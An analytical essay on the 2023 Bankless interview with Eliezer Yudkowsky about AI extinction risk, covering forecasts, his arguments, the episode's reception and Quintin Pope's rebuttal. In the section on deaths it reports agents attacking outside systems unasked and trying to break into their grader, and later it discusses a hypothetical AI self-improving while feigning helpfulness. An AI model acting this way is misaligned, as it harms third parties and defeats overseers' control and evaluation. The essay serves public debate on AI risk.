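The most dismissive listeners did not engage with the argument. Adams reported that some called it "doomerism", the latest version of a belief that every generation has about itself. People had wrongly expected nuclear weapons to end the world. Yudkowsky answered with a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace for estimating the chance of an event from its record alone. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If nuclear weapons are the only previous case, with n = 1 and s = 0, the rule gives a one in three chance that AI destroys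 the world. Adding nine more failed prophecies lowers the chance to one in twelve. Yudkowsky said that one could keep adding them, down to the neighbour who once announced that the sky was falling, and that by this method nobody should ever have worried about nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky argued that the number depends on which prophecies you choose to count, and that none of them contains any information about AI, so you have to study AI itself. He thought nuclear war had not happened because everyone understands what it would do and nobody profits from starting one. He compared AI to bombs made of laundry detergent that spit out gold. Bigger bombs produce more gold, until one is big enough to set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody can calculate that size, and the laboratories collecting the gold do not want to hear about the danger.

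Yudkowsky was right that a list of failed prophecies cannot refute him. The list could never include a correct prophecy of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. But the detergent story assumes the point in dispute, that there is a size at which the sky catches fire. He called this a scientific claim that evidence could prove false, and added that if evidence never does, everyone is dead.

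## What the interview said about timing, politics and what to do

Near the end of the interview, Adams compared himself to a patient with a terminal illness and asked how long people had left. Yudkowsky said he had no way of knowing, but that it could be three years or 15, or 16 if AI first went through the slump he was hoping for. He did not really expect people to have 50 years unless some giant catastrophe hit civilisation, and in the listener session he called even 30 unlikely.

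### Three years, or fifteen

He defended the wide range with examples. He said that two years before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, Fermi thought chain reactions were 50 years off, if possible at all, and that the Wright brothers said much the same about flight. Yudkowsky's own dated forecasts of 1999 and 2001 had failed, so his caution was sensible, but it leaves little to check. The three years ended in February 2026 without human extinction, which his "could be" allowed for, and the 15 years run until 2038. Only his doubt about 50 years commits him to much, and it can't be shown wrong before 2073.

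Other people's forecasts have since moved towards the early end of his range. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from writing all of a laboratory's code to superintelligence during 2027. In November, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. Roughly, they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

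Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues attribute a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8).

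These forecasts have changed considerably. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, although even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by then. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been steadier. He still gives a 50% chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028 and rejects the view of OpenAI's president that the AGI era has begun, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

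Adams had asked when everyone would die, but these people were all estimating when AI would reach certain abilities. If AI outdoes every expert in 2027 and people are still alive and in charge in 2038, Yudkowsky will have been roughly right about the technology but wrong about human extinction, which is what frightened the hosts.

### Right 80% of the time

Yudkowsky told the hosts that the basic weakness of language models was unreliability. They were useful for jobs where being right 80% of the time was enough, but not for those that required 99.999%. He hoped, but did not expect, that they would get stuck at that level of reliability, in that generation or the next, and that a ten-year slump would follow. He thought investors would waste most of their money, but that even 1% of $10 billion could accomplish something.

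Yudkowsky was right to expect progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also been too slow, and those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, who overshot only slightly. Yudkowsky gets limited credit because he gave no figure to score. He also admitted to the hosts that he had not seen ChatGPT coming.

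The best recent evidence on reliability comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from Google, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the worst model they charted scored 18.6%. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

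These questions are harder for models than ordinary easy ones, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Even so, 97% accuracy is well above 80% but means about 3,000 times as many mistakes as 99.999% would. In a job with ten steps that must all go right, if errors are independent, a system that is 80% reliable at each step finishes about one job in nine, and one that is 97% reliable finishes about three in four.

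Unreliability was a weaker barrier than Yudkowsky had hoped, because many jobs include a way of catching errors. A model can rewrite a program that fails its tests. If each independent try has an 80% chance of success and the test always catches failure, at least one of three tries will succeed 99.2% of the time. AI research contains a lot of such work, and METR's estimate suggests that models that still make visible mistakes are already speeding it up. Yudkowsky had said in passing that he did not think language models would be the technology that ended the world, though perhaps something like GPT-7 would. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so his remark about GPT-7 has not yet been tested.

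### A million deaths

Adams asked whether people would see the disaster approaching, as they can with global warming. Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed one million people.

This prediction would be proved wrong if weaker systems killed a million people and humanity survived. Almost nothing else that a living person could observe would settle the matter. A death toll of zero is equally consistent with AI being safe and with AI being about to kill everyone. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would not contradict the prediction, and if the prediction came true, nobody would survive to record it. If people lived alongside superintelligence for decades, that would be strong evidence against him, though he could still say that the end was yet to come.

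The prediction also needs a rule for attributing deaths, which Yudkowsky did not supply. If terrorists make a plague with a chatbot's help, the deaths might be attributed to the terrorists, the chatbot or both. He foresaw a related difficulty himself. If driverless cars crashed into each other and killed 100,000 people, he said, governments would pass rules about cars, and the laboratories working on AGI would carry on.

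Yudkowsky thought people learn little even from big disasters. COVID had killed a million people in the United States, but he saw no sign that the health authorities had learned from their mistakes with testing, or that anyone was installing ultraviolet lamps in public buildings to protect against the next airborne disease.

An incident in 2026 tests this more pessimistic claim, at least in part. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. The other was the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. He wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal,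 but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. So a warning without any deaths changed what at least one powerful person was asking for, which is more than Yudkowsky expected from a warning that killed 100,000 people.

### The heads of the laboratories

Yudkowsky told the hosts that the current heads of the major laboratories seemed to him "openly contemptuous" of the danger. He added that caring is easy to fake, because a company can hire a safety team and then redefine safety as stopping its chatbot from saying rude words. In the listener session, he said that OpenAI had set up an alignment department because some of its first funders had asked about ethics, and that he was unsure whether Anthropic's leaders were focused enough on the problem.

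"Contemptuous" was too sweeping even for 2023. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he had been working on the risks of AI since 2016, and Yudkowsky mentioned Anthropic as a place he might go to work. By September 2026 the word no longer fitted any leading figure's public statements. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei within hours that the industry had to slow down, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. According to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. He had already proposed an American-led body to vet new models before release and slow the industry if necessary, which Constantin's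 *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) compared to the organisation that polices Wall Street's brokers.

It is harder to judge whether they mean it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubted that the industry should be left to regulate itself.

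A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its chief executive's writing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help to improve the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay matters in a race. The 14-day wait looks short beside the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors do not seem to have seen much of a sacrifice. OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on Astra because of the risk of cyberattacks. After Astra's release, two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, complained that its reasoning had become worryingly harder for people to follow.

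Yudkowsky's claim about attitudes has aged badly, but statements of concern do not rebut his second claim, which does not depend on anyone's sincerity. He said that the laboratories could spend ten times as much on alignment and still not reach a tenth of what was needed, because nobody knew how to turn the money into the right knowledge.

### OpenAI's founding

Yudkowsky dated his despair to 2015. Musk had come to a conference on the risk of an AI disaster, and Yudkowsky thought powerful people might finally be taking notice. He did not name the conference, but the description fits one the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico that January. He said the conference led to OpenAI, which Musk, Altman and others announced in December, and he called it nearly the worst possible response.

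Yudkowsky complained that the founders had misidentified the danger. They feared that a small elite would control AI, so they promised to share it. He thought it made no difference who had AI if nobody could control it. He also thought sharing it would do harm, because any safe way of running a powerful AI would involve strict limits on how much it could think, and anybody with a copy could remove them. Musk had once compared building AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said Musk's solution was to put a summoning circle in every household.

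He also said that Musk chose openness because friends had been calling him a Luddite. He offered no evidence for this and did not mention that Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research shortly after the Puerto Rico conference, which undercuts the story. The argument about copying is stronger because it applies to any model whose safeguards a user can remove and does not depend on the motives of OpenAI's founders.

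By 2023 OpenAI kept its best models private and sold access to them. Yudkowsky called this an improvement, but not enough of one. He said that if he were dictator of OpenAI, he would rename it ClosedAI, end the deal with Microsoft, sell quietly to businesses and look for systems that were easier to align. He expected this to fail too, but with more dignity.

### Gold from laundry detergent

Countries have had nuclear weapons since the 1940s without destroying the world, and Adams asked why everyone building AI could not likewise agree to be very careful. Yudkowsky said AI was a lot harder. He explained why with an analogy about laundry detergent, which he used in both sessions and which begins with the Manhattan Project. Early in the project, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. They calculated that this was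 extremely unlikely, went ahead and were right. Yudkowsky credited their solid calculations rather than luck.

Yudkowsky then imagined a different kind of nuclear bomb. Real bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and difficult to make. His imaginary ones need only a heap of laundry detergent, produce gold for their makers, and ignite the atmosphere when they reach a size that no one can calculate. Hoffman thought the danger came from everybody using ChatGPT. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that people could run ChatGPT as often as they liked because running it did not make it smarter. In his analogy, the heap grows when a laboratory builds a more powerful model.

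Each change takes away something that nuclear arms control depends on. Inspectors can track a scarce material, but not one sold in every shop. Nobody makes money by starting a nuclear war, whereas the gold gives every company and country a reason to cheat. Without a known threshold, diplomats have no number to put in a treaty and scientists have no agreed answer to give politicians. A ban would have to bind even a dictator who wanted the gold and did not believe in the danger. Yudkowsky asked how the world could ever get to a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

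The detergent is the weakest part of the comparison. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of public policy asked the American government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which makes sense only if those chips are scarce like plutonium, not common like detergent. Their scarcity may not help for long, because better algorithms get more out of each chip, so any limit on cluster size would have to keep falling. The unknown threshold fits better. Amodei offered his 6 to 12 months as a worry, without a calculation, and METR could narrow its estimate of even one company's present speed only to a range of 1.3 to 3.

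Yudkowsky concluded that any hope lay in technical work. He said that technical problems at least have solutions in principle, and that anyone counting on a political solution had not understood the technical problem. This argument is poor even on his own terms, because his main complaint was that a solution would come too late, and politics could help by buying time. His own plan also began by buying time. When Hoffman asked what he would do with absolute power over AI for the 2020s, he said he would first shut down the large GPU clusters, then put the scientists on an island to look for a different way of building AI. Five weeks after the episode, he was calling for an international shutdown.

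Amodei objected to stopping in 2023 for a different reason. He argued that nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky wanted time to find a method that would replace neural networks, so he had less reason to wait for better models. A drawback of Amodei's approach is that the research gets going just as AI is advancing fastest. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, the extra year or two would have to begin almost immediately.

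Both have proposed ways to get it. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to bring in authoritarian governments, although he expects their compliance to be hard to check. Lifland and his colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would agree to anything so drastic, and so far they have not.

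### Advice to listeners

Adams asked what someone in their twenties who was shaken by the episode should do. Yudkowsky apologised for having no good answer. His one general message was not to make things worse by speeding up AI or announcing that a clever trick had solved alignment. He thought the interview would probably do more harm than good, because it would send him a crowd of people who believed they had brilliant ideas, of the kind he had been arguing against since about 2003.

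He recommended that people with the right talent attack other people's solutions before proposing their own. He said that any fool can design a code he cannot break himself, and that cryptographers identify experts by who can break other people's codes. People who found strange ways to make AI systems misbehave might therefore discover something that made alignment easier. He returned to the example of stored passwords as a test of aptitude. The best programmers add a different random string to each password before scrambling it, so that two people with the same password get different entries and a thief cannot crack both at once. He said that somebody who could think of this unprompted might try alignment.

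The advice suits problems that researchers can already study. When someone breaks a code, others can check the result, and nobody has died from the failure, so people can switch to a better code. Yudkowsky admitted that most of the systems that needed aligning did not exist yet, so a proposal could withstand every known attack and still fail on a more capable AI.

Yudkowsky warned crypto investors against starting their own research groups, saying that groups without a deep security mindset would produce fake research. He said money was safer with MIRI, and probably with Redwood Research, a small alignment laboratory. When Adams asked whom else the hosts should consult for a second opinion, Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano as his main technical critic and said that Robin Hanson would probably be happy to disagree at length.

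## The hosts' reaction and how the episode spread

Adams had planned to end the interview by asking whether crypto developers, by building property rights and programmable money, were giving AI systems an economy they could later use against people. When he reached the question nearly an hour and a half into the recording, he told Yudkowsky that the subject now felt pointless. He guessed that the answer was yes and that it made no difference, then moved on to what a listener could do about the danger.

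### The end of the interview

Hoffman had been looking for a comparison since about halfway through the interview, and he suggested *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists find a comet heading for Earth and most people prefer not to think about it. Later he asked whether the topic was one of despair and whether all hope was lost. Adams returned to the film as he thanked Yudkowsky, saying he felt like the news anchor who interviews the scientist and has no idea what to say, and Hoffman said he had had nothing to say for a while.

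Every Bankless episode closed with "action items" for listeners and a legal disclaimer. Adams was not sure what action to suggest, so he gave out MIRI's web address. He then apologised for how trite the disclaimer would sound and read out that crypto is risky and that listeners could lose everything. Yudkowsky laughed, and Hoffman remarked that crypto was apparently not as risky as AI.

### The introduction and the debrief

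The hosts taped their introduction soon after the interview, while Adams was still upset. He told listeners not to go on unless they were ready for an "existential crisis", and added that he was kind of serious. The interview had begun to affect him during the recording. He said that afterwards he wanted to refute Yudkowsky, and that he appreciated his honesty the way a patient might appreciate a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness. He also criticised himself for asking too many questions at once, and the blunt answers had caught both hosts unprepared.

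Hoffman had not expected the interview to affect Adams so strongly. He said he tends to shrug at such things and get on with his life, while other people take them more heavily. When Adams asked for counselling, Hoffman offered to put on his "psych hat". But the interview affected Hoffman too. In the live session with listeners, he stopped himself from raising more objections because he felt he was starting to bargain, like someone coming to terms with death.

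Adams had already read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing and heard him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, and he told Yudkowsky that he had never seemed so dire. In the listener session, Adams said the interview had shaken him because he had not heard the full argument for a while, Yudkowsky was plainly sincere, and Adams could now see the technology coming.

On 21 February, the day after the interview came out, the hosts released their 31-minute debrief to everyone, not only to paying subscribers. According to the listing for Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), this debrief was so good that they had to share it, and "the fate of humanity might depend on it". The listing also included an invitation to subscribe for more debriefs. In the debrief, the hosts discussed why an AI could not simply leave Earth and ignore us, a question they later put to Yudkowsky.

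### Tokens and transcripts

The hosts called the episode *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Bankless, 2023). They repeated their warning in its description, which also linked to a page where listeners could buy the episode as a collectible. Each collectible was a token on the Ethereum blockchain recording ownership of a picture, which was based on 19 seconds of Yudkowsky's answer about building good AIs to fight a bad one. Bankless issued 100 tokens and promised 10% of the proceeds to MIRI.

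The follow-up session on Twitter Spaces was partly a sales event for these tokens, and Adams called it a "collectibles call". Bankless announcements and promotion took up the first 15 minutes. A speaker using the name 0xLucas presented the collectible and mentioned that he was having a "mini existential crisis" of his own.

By 23 February, LessWrong users were discussing a link to the episode. The same week, Andrea Miotti and a user called remember posted a *Full Transcript* there because the podcast had "gotten a lot of traction". On 28 February, a user called vonk posted *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, which covers the listener session.

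Both transcripts contained many mistakes. Some were harmless, such as "fish-and-chain" reactions for the chain reactions Enrico Fermi doubted, in Miotti and remember's version, and "Elon Muck" for Elon Musk. Others changed what people had said. When Adams asked why an AI would hate us, Yudkowsky cut in to say that it doesn't, but the transcript ran his words into the question, so Adams seemed to answer himself. Yudkowsky also said that Robin Hanson would probably be happy to explain their disagreement at length, but in the transcript Yudkowsky offered to explain it himself.

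vonk had spent more than eight hours just correcting the words that the transcription software had misheard. The audio had gaps, Yudkowsky sometimes spoke fast, and vonk was not a native speaker of English, but nobody else seemed to have posted a transcript. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, doubted that readers could learn much from the result unless they took extreme care. On 13 March he published corrected versions of both conversations.

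Even Bensinger had to interpret in places. Yudkowsky had said that people "in crypto" are good at breaking things and are the reason nothing is on fire. Bensinger took him to mean cryptography and added the missing letters in brackets. One reader had understood "cryptocurrency", a natural mistake on this show. Miotti and remember fixed the small slips readers pointed out, but they missed Bensinger's message and did not adopt his text for at least another eight weeks. During that time, anyone who quoted their version could easily have misquoted the interview.

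The transcripts also brought LessWrong readers into the discussion. Many of them, unlike the crypto investors who followed Bankless, had known Yudkowsky's arguments for years, and they started writing posts in response. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices: (Maybe) the Best of All Possible Worlds*, which took its title from his phrase for neural networks, appeared on 4 April and earned 213 points in readers' votes. People on the site were still linking to the transcript in April 2025.

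### How many people watched

A copy of the video's YouTube page, saved no later than September 2025, shows 294,537 views (Bankless (2023)). The count covers as much as two and a half years, so it includes views from people who sought out the interview after Yudkowsky's TIME article of March 2023. It does not include listens through podcast apps.

It is hard to say how unusual that number was for the show. The best available comparison is the 1.5 million monthly downloads that the company reported at the end of 2021. In late February 2023, Bankless (2023) released four episodes in five days. At that pace, it would release 20 to 25 episodes a month, and 1.5 million downloads would average 60,000 to 75,000 per episode.

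By that estimate, the Yudkowsky video had four or five times the audience of an average episode. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different years and it compares YouTube views accumulated over years with a monthly average of podcast downloads. The true ratio could easily be two or ten.

The view count is also small for an episode with this reputation. Bankless had 250,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2022, so its own followers could have supplied most of the views. The responses to the episode are better evidence that it spread. Volunteers spent days transcribing it, an AI researcher wrote a long rebuttal, and in April the hosts brought on Robin Hanson for what they billed as a "highly anticipated sequel". But the volunteers and the researcher came from the circles around LessWrong, so their work shows that the interview spread among people who already cared about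 AI and is little evidence of whether it reached the general public.

### Why it may have spread

The episode was well timed, with ChatGPT still new and Bing's chatbot in the news. When Adams asked why he sounded so much more pessimistic than before, Yudkowsky said that he had run out of hopeful approaches and that AI had become powerful enough for him to say what he had long been thinking without people finding it absurd.

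Adams had heard Yudkowsky's 2018 interview with Harris, on much the same subject, without a crisis. By 2023 the technology was in the news, Yudkowsky had lost most of his hope, and Adams was asking the questions himself. Any of these changes could explain why the second conversation affected him more.

The hosts' distress is the best-documented possible cause of the episode's spread, since anyone can hear it on the recording. Listeners who could not judge the technical argument could still tell how two people like themselves took the news. The distress also looks genuine, because Adams called his own interviewing poor and the hosts dropped the part of the agenda that their regular audience would have cared about most.

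The hosts also used their distress to promote the episode. They put the phrase "existential crisis" in the description and on the page selling the tokens, and on YouTube they warned that once you dive in, "there's no going back". Such a warning attracts at least some of the people it is meant to deter. The hosts may have been badly shaken and also known that saying so would interest people.

Yudkowsky's bluntness clearly mattered to Adams, who said he had not expected such frank answers. Yudkowsky had less reason than most guests to be tactful, since he had no particular hopes for the interview. He called it an experiment and said that when everything is in ruins you might as well speak the truth. But bluntness can't fully explain why the episode spread, because he had been just as blunt nearly a year earlier in "Death with Dignity", which became famous mainly among people who already followed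 him. On the podcast, he said the same things to two hosts who argued back and were visibly upset by his answers.

The effect of the subject's novelty is harder to assess. Bankless said this was its first episode on AI, so many listeners were probably hearing the full argument for the first time. Hoffman described them as futurists who already expected to live alongside sentient AI, which may have made it easier for them to take the subject seriously. The episode also did well on LessWrong, where readers already knew the argument and may have been more interested in how outsiders reacted to it.

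The title is the easiest part of the episode's spread to explain. It states Yudkowsky's conclusion in four words, and the hosts thought it worked well enough to reverse it eight weeks later for Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023). Nobody can tell how many people would have clicked on a duller title.

The view count can't separate these causes, because the episode combined all of them. YouTube gives channel owners figures that would help. The title and the news would look more important if most viewers were non-subscribers who came from searches or recommendations, while the conversation itself would look more important if most came through shared links. A burst of views in late March would suggest that the TIME article had sent people back to the interview. Without such figures, the most likely explanation is that the news made people ready to listen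 and the hosts' reaction gave them a reason to share the episode. The first part has better support, since Yudkowsky and Adams both mentioned the change in AI, while few listeners have explained why they shared the recording.

### What listeners said

Most of the recorded reactions come from people who write comments, so it is impossible to know how common each reaction was. Some shared the hosts' alarm. Others told Adams that this was "doomerism", or the latest "AI death cult". One LessWrong reader responded with a post called *Eliezer is still ridiculously optimistic about AI risk*, which other readers voted down to minus ten points.

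The word "doomerism" caused an argument on LessWrong too. A user called mukashi, who worked on the evolution of bacteria and similar microbes, wrote that the more he heard Yudkowsky talk about AI risk, the more convinced he became that Yudkowsky was wrong. He thought the hosts were the sane ones and their objections were reasonable. He accepted that someone could build a very intelligent machine, but not that it would quickly become all-powerful. He wrote that some things are impossible even with 100,000 von Neumanns thinking for a million years. He was sad that doomerism had spread so much on a site he admired.

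Another user pointed out that Yudkowsky had started the site partly to produce people who could recognise the danger from AI. A third replied that Yudkowsky's purpose was beside the point, because people should believe AI will cause doom if and only if that is true.

Yudkowsky's manner put some readers off. In the interview, he complained that eminent scientists make fun of the danger without engaging with the arguments, citing François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for neural networks. Chollet had argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, is impossible. One commenter called it ludicrous to suggest that Chollet lacked a coherent technical view, and said Yudkowsky himself had made no significant technical contribution to the field.

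Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had easily refuted Chollet's argument in 2017, and that it would be dishonest to present Chollet as his leading opponent. The commenter then quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had called Chollet's certainty "wholly unwarranted", and said the same criticism applied to Yudkowsky. The certainty that had frightened Adams made the commenter trust Yudkowsky less. Another reader had serious doubts about Yudkowsky's reasoning on AI but still thought Chollet's argument was terrible.

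Others examined the argument in detail. An engineer wrote that a self-improving AI would soon run short of computing power, robots and hard enough tests, and would stall slightly above human level. A commenter with a doctorate in computer science replied that such an AI could overcome all three limits in about ten years while appearing perfectly helpful, and that people would probably be eager to assist it. They exchanged several more long messages without agreeing.

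One reader came away more certain about when AGI would arrive than Yudkowsky had been. He wanted an introduction for people in the AI industry, because he felt that Yudkowsky's tangents and idioms made him inaccessible to them. It had to be as pessimistic as MIRI, which he said put the chance of AGI within 15 years above 90%. Someone who knew people at MIRI called that figure wildly too confident. He wrote that some of them gave a 50% chance by about 2038, and that he believed Yudkowsky's figure was higher, but not 90%. The reader's best guess was that he had got his number from the moment in the interview when Yudkowsky mentioned three, 15 and 16 years.

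## Quintin Pope's written rebuttal

The most detailed reply to the episode came in March 2023 from Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher. He thought optimists tended to skip the pessimists' actual arguments, which Robin Hanson had also remarked on. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) went through the interview in order and answered it claim by claim.

Pope estimated the chance of doom at around 5%. He did not define "doom", but he was responding to a prediction of human extinction. He was disputing Yudkowsky's near certainty, though a 5% chance of extinction would still be alarming.

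Yudkowsky's main comparison for training an AI was natural selection, while Pope's was a child growing up. Pope worked on *shard theory*, an attempt to explain how people acquire their values and how engineers might guide a similar process in AI. Most of his objections follow from his view that people acquire values through a fairly simple process, close to the way neural networks already learn.

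### Whether existing methods lead to AGI

Yudkowsky doubted that the methods behind ChatGPT would lead to AGI, but feared that investors would fund the discovery of another method that would. Pope expected the existing methods to keep working. He listed eleven alternatives that researchers had tried, most without much success, including letting networks edit their own weights (the adjustable numbers), evolving network designs in simulation, and training networks to train other networks.

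This matters for safety because the advances that worked were usually compatible with existing ways of controlling models. The main method of control in 2023 was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores serve as rewards for the chatbot. Engineers can apply this method to a network of almost any design. One of the eleven alternatives, in which a model rewrites its own future training data, was itself an alignment method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Pope therefore expected new capabilities to cause ordinary engineering problems, not to make every safety technique useless at once.

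Pope's bet on neural networks trained first to predict text has done well. But he was describing systems that got only a little reinforcement learning afterwards. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on environments in which models earn rewards for completing tasks, according to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a review of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. This weakens Pope's case somewhat, because rewarding results pushes a model towards whatever gets them, rather than towards the human habits it learns by imitating human text.

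Pope also thought Yudkowsky set the bar for superintelligence too high, because an AI could transform or endanger the world while remaining worse than people at some tasks. GPT-4 beat most people in a range of exams but could not reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope expected general ability to rise smoothly, though perhaps fast, and did not see the sudden progress of Go programs as evidence against this. He wrote that a company could probably take about a second to train a network to sort lists better than any human, and nobody would take that as a sign of sudden progress in general intelligence.

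### Natural selection and gradient descent

Pope's central objection was to the argument that natural selection "trained" people to spread their genes and got people who use condoms. He thought this told us roughly nothing about how hard alignment is, because it compares two processes that act on different things. Pope divided every learning system into three levels:

| Level | In people | In AI systems |
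|---|---|---|
| The rules of learning | Genome | Training code |
| What the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| What it is doing at the moment | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Natural selection changes the top level. It shaped how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person's experience shaped the rest. A hunter's skills and opinions did not pass into his children's genes, so the children had to learn them again. Gradient descent changes the middle level, which contains an AI's knowledge and habits. Pope compared natural selection to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when all you can do is shape its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

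He added that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could favour brains that found sweetness rewarding but not brains that valued fitness itself. An AI trained on human writing learns the concept of human values early on, so its trainers can build on that concept.

Pope also argued that the analogy misdescribes what happened when the environment changed. The usual worry about AI is that a trained system will behave differently out of distribution. But modern people have new brains, built from much the same genome as prehistoric hunters' brains and trained from birth on different experiences, so they are not a case of one trained system moved to a new environment. Two systems with different training usually behave more differently from each other than one system does across two settings, so Pope thought the analogy made AI look less predictable than it is.

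He explained ice cream the same way. Natural selection left people with brain circuits that respond to sugar and fat. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits fire, and that person becomes more likely to seek it out. On this account nothing has gone wrong with the learning, since the person was rewarded for eating ice cream and came to like it. The lesson for engineers, Pope wrote, is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this is not easy, because the network that assigns the rewards is often trained too, and its makers do not know exactly what it rewards.

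Yudkowsky had also guessed that an AI trained to predict people might come to like things that resemble people but are easier to predict. Pope replied that systems almost never come to want the thing their training measures. Water runs downhill, but it does not dig out lake beds so that it can sink further. The brain constantly predicts what the eyes will see next, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the job easier. (After two readers objected, he conceded that he had overclaimed about people, since some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable things are.)

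This reply is awkward for an optimist, because if training a network to predict text does not give it the goal of predicting text, then training it to be helpful may not give it the goal of helping. Pope could answer that he never relied on a network adopting its score as a goal. He thought rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and habits came just before them, so a model rewarded for kind behaviour would acquire kind habits. That is plausible, but it means two models could earn the same reward for different reasons and learn different things from it.

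### How different could a mind be?

Yudkowsky asked the hosts to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with humanity in one tiny corner. He said people are all the same make of car with the same engine, painted slightly different colours. Pope called this extremely misleading. It takes three numbers to specify a point in a room, but only one to specify a point on a thread winding through the room. He expected the minds that people could build to lie on a few such threads, with vast empty spaces between them.

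As evidence, he cited researchers who had trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million weights by adjusting only 40 numbers, and others who had joined parts of separately trained networks into one that still worked. He also argued that because developers train most of their models on much the same human text, AI minds should be more like ours than the sphere suggests.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers found their 40 directions of adjustment by watching an ordinary training run, so they already knew where to look. It shows that a single training run follows a simple path, which is weaker evidence about how much two different AIs could differ. A LessWrong reader also pointed out that Yudkowsky's car analogy is quite compatible with Pope's thread analogy. If minds vary in 40 ways, each with two settings, there are about a trillion possible minds.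 If people differ in only three of those ways, humanity accounts for eight of them. Pope answered that training data matter more than design, and that networks trained on human text had already come surprisingly close to human behaviour.

Pope also appealed to data when he discussed the task of copying a strawberry down to its cells. He argued that alignment gets easier with more examples of the desired behaviour, and that there are no examples of people duplicating strawberries but a great many of people following instructions, doing science and trying not to break things. He would train an AI on these broad aims and then direct it to copy the strawberry under human supervision, just as the best AI poets are general language models prompted to write a poem.

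The same reader objected that the lack of precedents was the point of the strawberry example, and that the jobs people most want a powerful AI to do, such as stopping others from releasing dangerous ones, also have few precedents. Pope's plan works if good habits learned on familiar tasks carry over to unfamiliar ones, which is the point in dispute.

### Rockets and secret codes

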